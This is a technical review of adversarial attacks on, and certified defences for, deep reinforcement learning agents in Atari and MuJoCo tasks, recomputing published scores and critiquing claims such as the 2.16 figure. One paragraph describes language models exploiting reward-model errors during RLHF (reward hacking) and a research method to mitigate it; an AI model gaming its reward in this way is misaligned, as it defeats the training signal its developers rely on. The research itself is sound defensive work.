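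CAMP agents trained with noise outperformed the corresponding Gaussian agents in most tests. The difference was largest in Highway, where Gaussian agents lost much of their return at budgets of 0.4 and above while CAMP agents trained with noise were unaffected. An agent that repeats one safe action would also be unaffected, so these scores should be compared with that of the best constant action. In Bank Heist, the Gaussian agents' returns fell rapidly as the budget grew, while the CAMP agents lost less. The other Atari agents resisted both attacks fairly well under either training method.

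Tests without training noise give the clearest evidence that CAMP does more than help an agent cope with noise. In Highway, the CAMP agent trained at σ = 0 was more robust than the ordinary DQN at PGD budgets of 0.8 and above. In Cartpole, CAMP without training noise also helped against large perturbations. Neither result separates the effect of the radius loss from that of the imitation.

Wang and colleagues point out that these attacks use their budget from the first step instead of saving it for the moments that matter most. The attack algorithm, as printed, also adds no smoothing noise to the observations, so the scores may be for the trained network rather than the smoothed agent.

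### Certified radii in later training methods

CAMP still works only with discrete actions, and Wang and colleagues list smaller gains on Atari and longer training among its other limitations. Few papers have built on it. The closest later method is Ahmed's 2026 training recipe for teams of robots, which adds the MACER radius penalty to PPO.

A radius loss can inflate a DQN's training targets. PPO has no such targets, but it needs some randomness in its actions to explore. A radius loss can remove that randomness, because the easiest way to enlarge the radius is to choose one action with near certainty. Ahmed found that a penalty weight of 0.30 or more removed almost all of the randomness within a few iterations. The final recipe uses a weight of 0.05, applies the penalty as a separate update after each PPO update, and gives five times the usual bonus for varied actions.

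Ahmed's radius penalty failed when the agent learned from another agent's recorded play, so the source of the training data may matter for CAMP too. In CAMP's printed algorithm, the main network learns from its own episodes, but in the paper's text it learns from the reference network's episodes. If the text is right, CAMP could fail in the same way, although the main network would still receive the reference network's current action preferences.

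The certified radius has also been adapted to training language models from human feedback, where a model can exploit errors in the reward model that scores its answers (reward hacking). In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse whether training encourages or discourages an answer. They give less weight to answers for which a small change would do this.

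## Attacking a smoothed agent

An attack gives only an upper bound on an agent's worst-case reward. The true worst case lies between the reward under that attack and the certified lower bound, so a weak attack makes an agent look more robust than it is. Smoothing adds to this risk because the noise that protects the agent can also make the attacker's gradient calculations inaccurate.

### Attacks that look one step ahead

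The standard attack on a DQN is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step of the game, the attacker takes the true frame s and the action a* that the agent would choose, and looks for a small change Δ that raises the loss

L(Δ) = −log [ exp Q(s + Δ, a*) / Σ exp Q(s + Δ, a) ],

where the sum runs over all actions. The fraction is the softmax share of a*, so raising the loss makes a* less attractive relative to the other actions. The attacker computes the gradient of L with respect to every pixel, takes a small step along it, and returns to the nearest permitted frame if the step went over budget. It then repeats the process. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step instead.

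PGD does not take into account which action replaces a*. In Freeway, almost any action other than "up" hinders the agent's progress. Pong has six actions, but they form three pairs, and the two actions in each pair have nearly the same effect, so an attack can change the action while barely affecting the game.

For PPO, the attacker has to change a continuous action. Zhang and colleagues introduced two such attacks in 2020. In one, Maximal Action Difference (MAD), the attacker looks for the false observation that shifts the agent's action distribution furthest from the original, measured by KL divergence. If the spread of the distribution is fixed, this means moving the mean action as far as possible, whether or not the new action does any harm.

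Minimum Robust Sarsa (Min-RS) also estimates how much harm an action would do. The attacker first watches the agent play and trains a critic, a network that predicts the reward still to come after each action under the agent's policy. The attacker then perturbs the observation so that the agent takes an action with a low predicted value in the true state. A penalty during training keeps the critic's values similar for similar actions, because otherwise the attack could follow the critic's errors. "Minimum" presumably means that the attacker tries several critics and reports the lowest score.

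### Attackers that plan ahead

All three attacks choose each perturbation for its immediate effect. A stronger attacker may let the agent take a harmless action now if that leads it to a worse state later. The learned optimal adversary, which Sun and colleagues call the Optimal attack in their PPO tests, can do this because it trains on the agent's total reward.

The name describes the attacker's objective, which training may not achieve. For an Atari game, the adversary would have to learn which of 7,056 pixels to change in every frame. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), a different team from the one behind S-DQN, point out in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that such a problem can become intractable. Their alternative, PA-AD, divides the task as PA-ATLA does: a learned "director" chooses which way to push the agent's policy, and an "actor" computes the perturbation. Against a DQN, the director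 only has to choose a harmful action from at most 18, and the actor then uses a gradient step to try to make the agent take it.

The division relies on a theorem about the set of policies that an attacker can force on the agent within its budget. At least one of the most harmful policies lies on the outer boundary of this set, where the attacker can push no further in the same direction. The director therefore needs to learn only the direction, since the actor can push as far as the budget allows. But the attack is guaranteed to be the strongest only if the director finds the best direction and the actor reaches the boundary. A single gradient step may not reach it, especially if noise or a denoiser lies between the observation and the action.

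### Gradients at a point the agent never uses

Ordinary PGD computes its gradient at the attacked frame without noise, but a smoothed agent acts only on noisy copies of that frame. In Pong at σ = 0.1, these copies are about 8.4 away from it in ℓ2 distance. A perturbation that changes the network's action on the noise-free frame may have little effect on its actions on the noisy copies, which decide the vote.

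A one-dimensional example shows how the gradient can even point the wrong way. Let x be the perturbation, and suppose the best action's lead over the runner-up is

g(x) = 1 − 2x + 0.1 sin(50x).

At x = 0 the slope is −2 + 5 = 3, so an attacker who wants to shrink the lead decreases x to −0.023, where g has fallen to 0.95. Averaging over noise with σ = 0.1 multiplies the sine term by exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004, which almost eliminates the ripple. The smoothed lead is then 1 − 2x, so the attacker has raised it to 1.05 and should have increased x instead.

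S-DQN's denoiser may make the problem worse. It was trained only on frames with noise at level σ, so a noise-free frame is unlike anything it was trained on, and its gradient there may be a poor guide to how it treats the noisy frames it receives in play.

### Smoothed Attack

Sun and colleagues designed Smoothed Attack to correct this. Its PGD version, S-PGD, works as follows:

1. Find a*, the action that the smoothed agent would choose for the true frame.
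2. Add fresh Gaussian noise at level σ to the current attacked frame.
3. Pass the result through the denoiser and the Q-network, and compute the loss L.
4. Move the attacked frame along the gradient, keep the change within the budget, and return to step 2.

The attacker hands over the final frame without the noise from step 2, and the agent adds its own. The same change to the gradient step turns PA-AD into S-PA-AD. Sun and colleagues compared the versions on S-DQN built on a plain DQN, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05:

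| Attack | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 34.0 | 47,480 |
| PGD | 19.4 | 32.0 | 17,740 |
| S-PGD | 18.4 | 6.6 | 0 |
| PA-AD | 19.4 | 19.8 | 0 |
| S-PA-AD | 18.6 | 13.0 | 0 |

The ordinary attack, PGD, can be very misleading. On Freeway, the agent seems almost unaffected by PGD, but S-PGD removes four fifths of its score. The remaining score is far below the 22 or so that an agent can get by always moving up, so S-PGD must often be making the agent wait or move back.

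Accounting for the noise helps PA-AD less. Its director learns from games against the smoothed agent, so its choices already reflect the noise even if the gradient step doesn't account for it. In RoadRunner, ordinary PA-AD already reduces the score to zero, so the smoothed version can't do better.

The paper's main claim is that Smoothed Attack is 1.89 times as effective as existing attacks. This figure appears to be the average of two ratios, 2.62 for PGD and 1.15 for PA-AD, each based on an average over the three games. There is no clear improvement in Pong, where the PGD scores are 19.4 ± 2.1 and 18.4 ± 2.1 over five episodes each. The difference is smaller than its standard error of about 1.3 points.

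The comparison also suggests that the scores under attack reported for smoothed DQNs in CROP may be too high. According to Sun and colleagues, Wu and colleagues attacked all of these agents with ordinary PGD. The agents' certificates don't depend on any attack, so they aren't affected.

### Why PPO shows no clear difference

For PPO, adding noise to the attack made little difference. These are the scores of plain S-PPO under both versions:

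| Task and attack version | MAD | Min-RS | Optimal | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, ordinary | 4,386 | 3,203 | 944 | 1,077 |
| Walker, smoothed | 4,637 | 3,225 | 949 | 1,224 |
| Hopper, ordinary | 2,765 | 1,049 | 995 | 1,190 |
| Hopper, smoothed | 2,910 | 1,057 | 979 | 1,114 |

The smoothed attacks left the agent with more reward than the ordinary attacks in six of the eight comparisons, so Sun and colleagues used the ordinary attacks in their PPO tests. They do not explain why the smoothed attacks were usually weaker.

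The adversary in the Optimal attack learns from the rewards of a noisy agent. It does not need a gradient through the agent's network, so there is no noise-free gradient to correct.

MAD, Min-RS and PA-AD do follow gradients, but the gradient at the true state is probably more useful for attacking PPO than DQN. S-PPO uses a simple network on a short list of sensor readings, without a denoiser, so its response may change gradually enough for that gradient to point in roughly the right direction. A rough direction is also more useful against continuous actions, because any movement in that direction changes the torque somewhat, whereas a perturbation against S-DQN has no effect until it changes the outcome of the vote.

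Noise can also weaken an attack. A gradient computed from one noisy copy varies at random, which could explain why both MAD scores rose, by 251 points in Walker and 145 in Hopper. To test these explanations, a researcher could measure the angle between the noise-free gradient and the average gradient over many noisy copies. If the angle is small for S-PPO and large for S-DQN, the difference between their networks explains most of the result.

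### Spending a budget on the moments that matter

The attacks above get a fresh budget at every step. Kumar and colleagues built one for a fixed ℓ2 budget over the whole episode, where the attacker also has to decide when to act. Against a DQN, it works like this at each step:

1. Compute the Q-values for the true observation, and list the actions whose values are at least λ below the best.
2. For each listed action, use PGD to look for a perturbation within the remaining budget that makes the agent take it. Stop as soon as the agent's choice switches.
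3. Use the perturbation that leads to the worst action. If none works, leave the observation alone and save the budget.

The threshold λ keeps the attacker from using its budget to cause harmless mistakes. In Pong, Kumar and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and reported the most damaging one for each budget. The squared lengths of the perturbations can sum to at most B², so an early perturbation of length 0.6B leaves 0.8B for later ones, rather than 0.4B.

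PGD and S-PGD only push the agent away from its preferred action, whereas this attack pushes it towards a particular bad one. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes theoretical work that found targeted attacks can explore more of an agent's possible behaviour.

For DDPG in Mountain Car, where actions are continuous, the attacker minimises the estimated value of the agent's action in the true state plus a penalty proportional to the squared size of the perturbation. The penalty has a similar role to λ, because a large perturbation is worthwhile only if it lowers the value substantially.

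These attacks worked well on undefended agents but appeared to fail on smoothed ones, which kept much more reward than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak.

In their appendix, they suggest one difficulty for the attacker. A smoothed classifier combines its responses to many noisy copies of its input, so an attacker who changes the average response changes the output. Their agent acts on a single noisy copy of its observation, so it may still choose the original action even if the attacker has made a bad action best on average.

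The stopping rule may add to this problem. Stopping once the preferred action switches makes sense against an undefended agent, because any further change wastes budget. But at that point a smoothed agent's average Q-values for the two actions are almost equal, so it may still take the original action about half the time. The perturbation uses budget whichever action the agent takes. Continuing past the switch would use more budget per attack but succeed more often.

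An agent that votes over several noisy copies of its observation is more predictable than one that uses a single copy. Suppose there are only two actions and an attack makes the bad one win on 60% of the copies. An agent that uses one copy takes the bad action 60% of the time, while one that uses five takes it 68% of the time and one that uses a hundred about 97%. If the bad action wins on only 40% of the copies, the hundred-copy agent takes it less than 3% of the time. A result for one number of copies may therefore not hold for another.

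The certificate is certainly loose to some extent, because it is exact only for an artificial game in which one number at one step determines the outcome. But this doesn't show that the attack was strong. A better test would train an adversary that observes its remaining budget, so it can learn when to use it. Cartpole would be a good first environment, since Kumar and colleagues trained an agent with five-frame inputs on it in about 16 minutes.

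### Averaging over many noisy copies

S-PGD uses one noisy copy per gradient step, while Kumar and colleagues average the Q-values over 128 copies before computing the gradient. They credit this technique to Salman and colleagues' work on smoothed classifiers. They also keep the same 128 noise samples throughout the search for a perturbation, so the objective doesn't change between steps.

Averaging matters most when each pixel's influence is small compared with the variation from copy to copy. Suppose a pixel's average gradient is a tenth of the standard deviation between copies. If the variation is roughly normal, one copy gives the correct sign 54% of the time. The average of 128 copies has a standard deviation about 11 times smaller and gives the correct sign 87% of the time. An ℓ∞ attack typically moves every pixel by a fixed amount according to this sign, so with one copy its steps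 mostly cancel out. Over many steps, the pixel's net movement in the right direction is 8% of what perfect signs would give with one copy, and 74% with 128 copies.

S-PGD draws fresh noise at each step, so a long run with small steps also averages over many noisy copies. Sun and colleagues do not report the number or size of the steps, so it's hard to judge how much averaging took place. The Freeway result shows that their settings were good enough to do great damage in at least one game.

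Which quantity the attacker averages also matters. If p is the softmax share of the original action on one copy, the gradient of S-PGD's loss with respect to that action's Q-value has size 1 − p. Copies that already favour another action therefore influence the attack much more than copies where p is near 1. Against a voting agent, this can waste effort on votes the attacker has already won. Averaging the shares before taking the logarithm would follow the vote more closely, because it gives little weight to copies where p is already near zero.

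### Signs of a weak attack

Evaluators can often spot a weak attack from the results. Under the strongest attack, reward cannot rise with the budget, because an attacker with a larger budget can always reuse a smaller perturbation. In Pong, however, S-DQN on a plain DQN scores 16.6 ± 4.4 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 and 18.4 ± 2.1 at 0.05. With five episodes per score, this 1.8-point rise has a standard error of about 2.2, so chance can explain it. Even so, 16.6 is the better estimate of the worst-case reward at 0.05 too.

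WocaR, an agent without smoothing, is a clearer case. In Freeway, it scored 20.6 ± 0.8 at a budget of 0.03 and 22.0 ± 0.0 at 0.05. The stronger perturbation may have made the agent move up more consistently. PGD's loss doesn't reflect this because it measures the change in the agent's preference, not the score.

Another sign that an attack is too weak is that a simpler one does more damage. PA-AD can plan ahead, unlike PGD, yet in Freeway S-DQN on a plain DQN scores 13.0 under S-PA-AD and only 6.6 under S-PGD. The gap is more than four standard errors, so S-PA-AD did not find the strongest attack. In Pong the order reverses, and S-DQN on RADIAL scores 20.8 under S-PGD and 14.0 under S-PA-AD. An evaluation that used only one of these attacks would have missed serious weaknesses in one of the two games.

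The PPO results show the same problem. In Walker, S-ATLA scored 5,010 under the Optimal attack, which is above its clean reward of 4,897, but only 2,170 under Min-RS. The adversary trained for the Optimal attack had not learned an effective attack. Across the 12 S-PPO agents in Walker and Hopper, the Optimal attack gave the lowest score for five, PA-AD for four, Min-RS for three and MAD for none. MAD had no measurable effect on S-PPO with SGLD in Hopper, where the score under attack was 2,896 and the clean reward was 2,894.

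Similar results from different attacks are more reassuring. In Walker, S-PPO with SGLD scored 4,241 under Min-RS, 4,085 under the Optimal attack and 4,026 under PA-AD. Because these attacks search in different ways, they are less likely to have all missed the same large weakness. They could still have missed one if, for instance, finding it took far more training than either learned adversary received.

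The number of episodes limits what any of these checks can detect. Each attacked DQN score is an average over five episodes, compared with 50 for PPO and 1,000 for most of the attacks by Kumar and colleagues. With the spread seen in Pong, it would take about 35 episodes per attack for a one-point difference to equal two standard errors. More episodes reduce the random error in a score but can't correct for a weak attack.

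Another useful check is to raise the attack budget until the agent fails. S-PGD barely affects the Pong agent with σ = 0.1 at any budget up to 0.05, which could mean either that the agent is robust or that the attack is ineffective. The same attack reduced the score of the agent with σ = 0.05 to −11.0 at a budget of 0.04 and −20.6 at 0.05, so it can defeat a denoised Pong agent once the budget approaches the noise level. If the same ratio holds, the agent with σ = 0.1 should collapse at a budget between 0.08 and 0.1, and observing that collapse would support its high scores at smaller budgets.

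### Newer attacks

Much of the recent work on attacks drops the small-norm limit or adds a requirement that the false observations look natural. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) lists several examples from 2023 and 2024. One attack moves observations in directions that many agents, even robustly trained ones, are sensitive to. Illusory attacks are designed to make the whole sequence of false observations resemble normal play, and temporally coupled attacks account for how perturbations relate from one step to the next.

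SHIFT, the diffusion-based attack from 2025, uses the gradient of the agent's Q-function to steer each false frame it generates towards one that would make the agent choose a poor action. A second network corrects features that look unrealistic. SHIFT-O generates frames from the true history, while SHIFT-I generates them from the false frames already shown to the agent, so SHIFT-I can maintain an imaginary game over many steps.

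Sun and colleagues, in the SHIFT paper, compared it with earlier attacks on DP-DQN, the agent with a diffusion denoiser. These are the results in Freeway:

| Attack | Score | Steps with a changed action |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% |
| PGD, budget 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| PA-AD, budget 1/255 | 30.8 | 6.5% |
| PA-AD, budget 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

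The SHIFT paper's explanation is that small-norm attacks can't change what a frame shows, but the PGD rows could also mean that the attack didn't work properly against the denoiser. A budget 15 times larger changed no more of the agent's actions, which would be surprising for a working attack. DP-DQN adds random noise before it denoises, so a gradient that ignored this noise could fail for the same reason that ordinary PGD failed on S-DQN. Repeating the test with gradients averaged over the defence's noise would separate the two explanations.

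SHIFT may not be as strong as it could be. Against DP-DQN in Freeway, SHIFT-I reduced the score to 10.6 when it steered every frame, but to 7.4 when it steered only a quarter of them. It chose those frames by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, much as Kumar and colleagues choose when to use their budget. An attacker allowed to steer every frame could also have steered only those.

The main SHIFT results cover two diffusion-based defences but no agent with Gaussian smoothing. Published tests of any of these newer attacks on such an agent are hard to find. SHIFT would be practical to try, because its diffusion model needs training only once per game and then works against different agents.

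Since 2024, researchers have mostly attacked smoothed agents with older methods. Wang and colleagues ran PGD and AutoPGD attacks on CAMP in 2025. As printed, these attacks add no smoothing noise, so they may have the flaw that Smoothed Attack was designed to fix.

*RoAd-RL* (2026) is a benchmark that includes Gaussian noise among the defences it adds to trained agents at test time. It attacks them with FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which changes the few most influential inputs. Each combination of agent, attack and defence gets 600 episodes over five budgets from 0 to 0.05. The benchmark summarises the five results as the area under the curve of reward against budget, relative to the clean score. An agent that collapses only at the largest budget can still do well on this measure, so the separate scores at each budget are more informative. Results for the Gaussian-noise defence also depend on whether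 the attacks sample the noise when computing gradients.

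## Judging a claim that the gap has closed

*Breaking the Barrier*, by Sun and colleagues, claims in its abstract that its smoothed agents keep 2.16 times as much reward under the strongest attack as earlier smoothed agents, and 2.13 times as much as robust agents without smoothing. The paper also reports the raw scores, so a reader can recompute both figures and see what they depend on.

### Rebuilding the 2.16

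The 2.16 is the average of two ratios, both measured under the PA-AD attack. For DQN, the best new agent has a normalised score of 0.669 and the best earlier smoothed agent has 0.265, a ratio of 2.52. For PPO, the scores are 0.604 and 0.336, a ratio of 1.80.

Normalising puts the three games on one scale so that their scores can be averaged. Sun and colleagues don't print the formula, but a simple one reproduces their values. It adds 21 to the Pong score and divides the result by 42. For the other two games, it divides the score by the plain DQN's clean score, 34.0 in Freeway and 48,320 in RoadRunner. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, S-DQN on RADIAL scored 14.0 in Pong, 32.0 in Freeway and 11,220 in RoadRunner. Normalising these scores gives the first row below.

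| Agent under PA-AD | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-DQN on RADIAL | 0.833 | 0.941 | 0.232 | 0.669 |
| RADIAL+RS | 0 | 0.641 | 0.154 | 0.265 |
| SA-DQN+RS | 0 | 0.665 | 0.024 | 0.230 |
| WocaR+RS | 0 | 0.641 | 0 | 0.214 |

The earlier agents get 81% to 100% of their average from Freeway, where an agent can score about 22 by always moving up. An agent that scored 22.2 there and nothing in the other two games would average 0.218, the value published for WocaR+RS at four of the five PGD budgets.

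If we measure Freeway from 22.2 instead of zero, and count anything lower as zero, S-DQN's average falls to 0.63 and that of RADIAL+RS to 0.05. The ratio between them rises from 2.5 to 12. Neither ratio is very useful, because the denominator is close to zero and depends on where the scale starts. The difference between the two averages is more stable, at 0.40 on the published scale and 0.58 on the scale starting at 22.2.

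Pong contributes 0.28 of that 0.40, Freeway 0.10 and RoadRunner 0.03. RADIAL+RS loses every point in Pong even without an attacker, so more than two thirds of the DQN gain comes from being able to play in noise at all. The RoadRunner scores of 11,220 and 7,420 are less than two standard errors apart. The ratio also doesn't apply to the agents that Kumar and colleagues trained with noise.

For PPO, the scale runs from zero to the highest score in each task's results. In Walker that is 5,010, which S-ATLA reached under attack. The new agent, S-PPO with SGLD, beats WocaR+RS by 4,026 to 1,765 in Walker but only by 1,523 to 1,208 in Hopper. Another earlier smoothed agent, PA-ATLA+RS, beats the new agent in Hopper, scoring 1,866 under the same attack. Averaging scores over the two tasks before picking the best earlier agent hides the new agent's loss in Hopper.

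The choice of attack does not exaggerate the new agents' advantage, however. If every PPO agent is judged by its worst result across the four attacks, the PPO ratio rises from 1.80 to 2.16. If every DQN agent is judged by its lower score in each game, the DQN ratio rises from 2.52 to 2.84. The new agents therefore do improve on these particular agents, but the exact size of the gain means little.

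### Clean reward in the same agent

A claim to have closed the gap should hold for a single agent, but the best clean scores and the best attacked scores come from different agents. S-DQN on a plain DQN has a normalised clean score of 0.989, compared with 1.000 for the plain DQN without smoothing, but it scores only 0.442 under PA-AD. The RADIAL version used for the headline result scores 0.669 under PA-AD, but its clean score is lower, at 0.929.

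Similarly, S-PPO with SGLD has a clean score of 0.840, compared with 0.870 for plain PPO and 0.869 for WocaR+RS. The two headline agents therefore lose 7% (DQN) and 3% (PPO) of the clean reward of plain agents, which is small relative to the protection they gain. For DQN, the headline agent's clean score is still far above the 0.424 of the best "+RS" agent. For PPO, there was little clean reward to recover because WocaR+RS already nearly matched the plain agent.

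### Attacked budgets and certified budgets

On a single 84-by-84 frame, the strongest Atari attack can reach an ℓ2 size of 4.2, which is 840 times the largest certified per-step budget. Sun and colleagues do not state the frame size or the number of frames per input. If the network received four such frames and the attacker could change all of them, the ℓ2 size could reach 8.4, or 1,680 times that budget.

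The mismatch remains with the whole-game budget of 0.25. Attacking a single frame at 0.05 would take 17 times that budget, and even at 0.01, the weakest attack tested, it would take more than three times. In Walker, the certified budget for the episode is 0.32 and the tested attack can use 0.31 in one step, so the certificate covers an attacker who attacks at full strength in only one of the 1,000 steps.

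Playing more sample games would not remove this difference. Over 2,500 frames, the strongest Atari attack has an episode budget of 210. The reward certificate depends on that budget divided by σ, so keeping the ratio at 2.5, the highest value certified in Pong, would require σ = 84 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Certifying a single action needs less noise. With 10,000 unanimous votes and the exact binomial method, σ = 1.2 would cover an ℓ2 change of 4.2. But even at σ = 0.15, S-DQN scored about two thirds lower than the plain agent in RoadRunner.

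Therefore, none of the Atari scores measured under attack is certified. An agent can do well in both kinds of test, but the certificate doesn't confirm its score under attack.

### One name, several agents

The results published as S-DQN come from agents that draw different numbers of noisy copies per step, and so do those published as S-PPO. The numbers of copies used in the attack tests are inferred from the clean scores, which match those published for five copies in Pong and a hundred in Walker.

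| Result | Copies per step, S-DQN | Copies per step, S-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Score under attack | 5 (inferred) | 100 (inferred) |
| Certified radius or action bound | 100 | 100 |
| Reward lower bound | 1 | 1 |

The difference matters most for the reward bound. An agent that draws m copies of an observation receives the attacker's perturbation m times, each time with fresh noise. Concatenated, the copies form a single observation in which the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is √m times as large, while σ stays the same. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues therefore applies to such an agent only if the attack budget is divided by √m.

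If adding copies left the distribution of unattacked scores unchanged, a bound that holds at a budget of 0.005 for the one-copy S-DQN would hold only at 0.0022 for the five-copy agent. For S-PPO in Walker, the largest budget would fall from 0.01 to 0.001. More copies usually help a DQN play better and allow a larger certified radius, but they weaken this guarantee on the total reward. The general theorem can't avoid this loss, though a proof that used the details of the voting rule might.

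The confidence level also needs checking. Sun and colleagues allow each bound in the radius a 5% chance of being wrong at each step, which permits 125 errors per bound over a game of 2,500 steps. For all the bounds in the game to hold at once with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's margin for 100 copies would have to increase from 0.12 to 0.24. This would reduce the largest possible radius at σ = 0.1 from 0.116 to about 0.07.

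### Robust agents that use no noise

The 2.13 compares the same two new agents with the best unsmoothed ones. The ratios are 0.669/0.248 for DQN and 0.604/0.383 for PPO. For DQN, the advantage depends on the attack budget, as the normalised scores under PGD show:

| ℓ∞ budget | Best S-DQN | Best unsmoothed agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.945 | 0.947 | 1.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.932 | 0.770 | 1.2 |
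| 0.03 | 0.830 | 0.337 | 2.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.788 | 0.208 | 3.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.735 | 0.216 | 3.4 |

At an attack size of 0.01, smoothing brings no advantage. From 0.04 upwards, the unsmoothed agents have fallen to the level of a Freeway agent that only moves up, so the ratio mostly reflects their collapse. The first row is the relevant one for attacks of two or three grey levels, and the last two are relevant for attacks of ten or more.

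The unsmoothed agents in this comparison date from 2020 to 2022, so the comparison leaves out newer ones such as SortRL. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) builds SortRL around a network whose output can't change quickly as its input changes.

### SortRL

Each unit in a SortRL network adds a constant to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and forms a weighted sum. The weights are (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, with ρ between 0 and 1, so they never add up to more than 1. None of these steps can increase the largest change, so if no input changes by more than ε, the unit's output can't either. The same is true of the whole stack of layers, so the network is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm.

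As with smoothing, the certificate follows from the Lipschitz property, and the action can't change while ε is less than half the gap between the top two scores. Smoothing gets this property by averaging over noise, and only for a transformed vote share. SortRL's raw output is already Lipschitz, so one pass through the network gives the radius.

These networks are hard to train by ordinary reinforcement learning because their layers' outputs are never negative, and the averages used to remove the resulting bias keep shifting as the agent learns. Nie and colleagues therefore train an ordinary DQN first and record 100,000 frames with the actions it chose. The SortRL network learns to copy those actions, while a second loss widens the gap between its top two scores wherever it already agrees with the DQN. CAMP later combined imitation with widening this gap in a similar way.

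The closest budgets for comparison are 5/255 (0.0196) for SortRL and 0.02 for S-DQN. Each cell gives the clean score, then the score under PGD.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SortRL | 21.0 → 21.0 | 33.9 → 33.9 | 43,697 → 40,905 |
| S-DQN on RADIAL | 21.0 → 21.0 | 33.0 → 32.6 | 39,380 → 40,480 |
| S-DQN on SA-DQN | 21.0 → 20.6 | 30.0 → 29.6 | 44,560 → 37,920 |
| S-DQN on plain DQN | 20.4 → 20.4 | 34.0 → 31.4 | 47,480 → 3,460 |

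On the scale used for the headline, SortRL would score 0.948 under attack, compared with 0.932 for S-DQN on RADIAL. At this budget, smoothed agents no longer have an advantage over agents without noise.

Comparisons between papers are often unreliable, but two shared baselines support this one. At the same budgets, Nie and colleagues report SA-DQN scores of −19.8, 27.7 and 3,350 in the three games, and Sun and colleagues report −19.4, 27.2 and 3,240. RADIAL's scores in Pong and Freeway also agree to within about a point. The PGD attacks in the two papers therefore seem similarly strong, at least against ordinary networks.

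PGD may be weaker against SortRL. SortRL's weights shrink geometrically, so the gradient depends mostly on a few inputs and may contain little information about how to change the rest. For larger budgets, Nie and colleagues added longer PGD runs and several one-step attacks with random starting points, but no learned attacker like PA-AD.

SortRL's certificates don't depend on the attack. When every pixel can change by up to one grey level, 100.0% of its actions in Pong provably stay the same, as do 99.94% in Freeway and 99.98% in RoadRunner. Changing every pixel by one grey level gives an ℓ2 distance about three times the best radius for any S-DQN. Older agents can have such certificates too. Nie and colleagues report 99.82% for RADIAL in Freeway and 99.42% in RoadRunner, although Sun and colleagues list RADIAL as having no robustness guarantee.

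When every action in a game is certified, the attacker can't change any of them, so the agent is sure to get its clean score. In Pong, SortRL and SA-DQN both have 100.0% of their actions certified, so their score of 21 is guaranteed in the tested games against an attacker who can change every pixel in every frame by up to one grey level. S-DQN's reward bound covers some attacks that this guarantee doesn't. With an episode budget of 0.25, the attacker can change one pixel in one frame by 63 levels, far beyond SortRL's limit of one.

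The comparison is incomplete for budgets above 0.02. In Freeway, SortRL scored 27.2 at 20/255 (about 0.078), a larger budget than any in the S-DQN tests. The next-best agent at that budget scored 21.2, about the same as an agent that always moves up. RoadRunner at budgets from 0.03 to 0.05 would be the most useful test, because the S-DQN agents differ most from one another there.

### Minimising the largest error

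Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, question whether an agent must give up clean reward to be robust. They assume that a small perturbation never changes which action is best. An agent with exact Q-values would then choose the same action from the perturbed observation as from the true one, so the policy that is optimal without an attacker would also be optimal under attack.

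Li and colleagues attribute the weakness of ordinary DQNs to training that reduces average error rather than the largest error. They prove in an example task that a network can have a small average error and still have a narrow spike of error close to almost every state. An attacker needs only one spike within reach. In the same example, limiting the largest error confines the vulnerable states to a small region. Their agent, CAR-DQN, therefore trains on an approximation of the largest Bellman error, which is the worst mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation.

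The argument depends on how often the assumption fails. The assumption is plausible in Atari, where changing each pixel by a few grey levels doesn't move the ball, but less so in Hopper, where changing a joint angle by 0.075 puts the robot in a different posture that may need a different action.

Li and colleagues show that the exceptions lie close to discontinuities in the true Q-values or to states where two actions tie for best. They estimate the exceptions' volume at about ε^d in a d-dimensional state space, which would be right if ties occurred only at isolated points. But if "left" is best on one side of a surface and "right" on the other, the exceptions form a layer around the surface, with a volume proportional to ε. The small tasks that Zhang and colleagues built, in which the optimal policy fails under attack, are also real exceptions.

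CAR-DQN and S-DQN both appeared at ICML in 2024, so neither team could easily have tested the other's agent. Li and colleagues claim top-tier results on various benchmarks. The code for both agents is public, so a third team could test them under the same attacks. In 2025, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* extended the argument to methods that train a policy directly.

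### When each approach is the better choice

Smoothing works with any network, even one whose weights the defender can't inspect, whereas SortRL needs its own type of layer and a teacher to copy. Smoothing also gives action bounds for continuous control, while SortRL's certificate applies to discrete actions. At large budgets, smoothed agents have better published scores. In RoadRunner at a budget of 0.05, S-DQN on SA-DQN scores 27,160 under PGD, and the best unsmoothed agent tested by Sun and colleagues scores 620.

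An agent without noise is simpler to run and check, because it needs only one pass through the network per decision. Its certificate has no sampling error and applies to the exact agent that plays. For a game with discrete actions and attacks of up to about five grey levels, SortRL looks like the better starting point. Smoothing is the stronger candidate when the network can't be changed, the actions are continuous, or the attacks are larger.

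S-DQN and SortRL can probably be combined. S-DQN did best under attack with a robust base agent, and a SortRL network could serve as that base. The denoiser can amplify a small change in its input, which would invalidate SortRL's own certificate, but the smoothing certificate would still hold.

### Replications

Two teams report similar scores for SA-DQN and RADIAL, which supports the baseline scores used in the 2.13 figure, though both teams may have tested the same released models. The S-DQN and S-PPO scores come from one group, and independent replications are hard to find.

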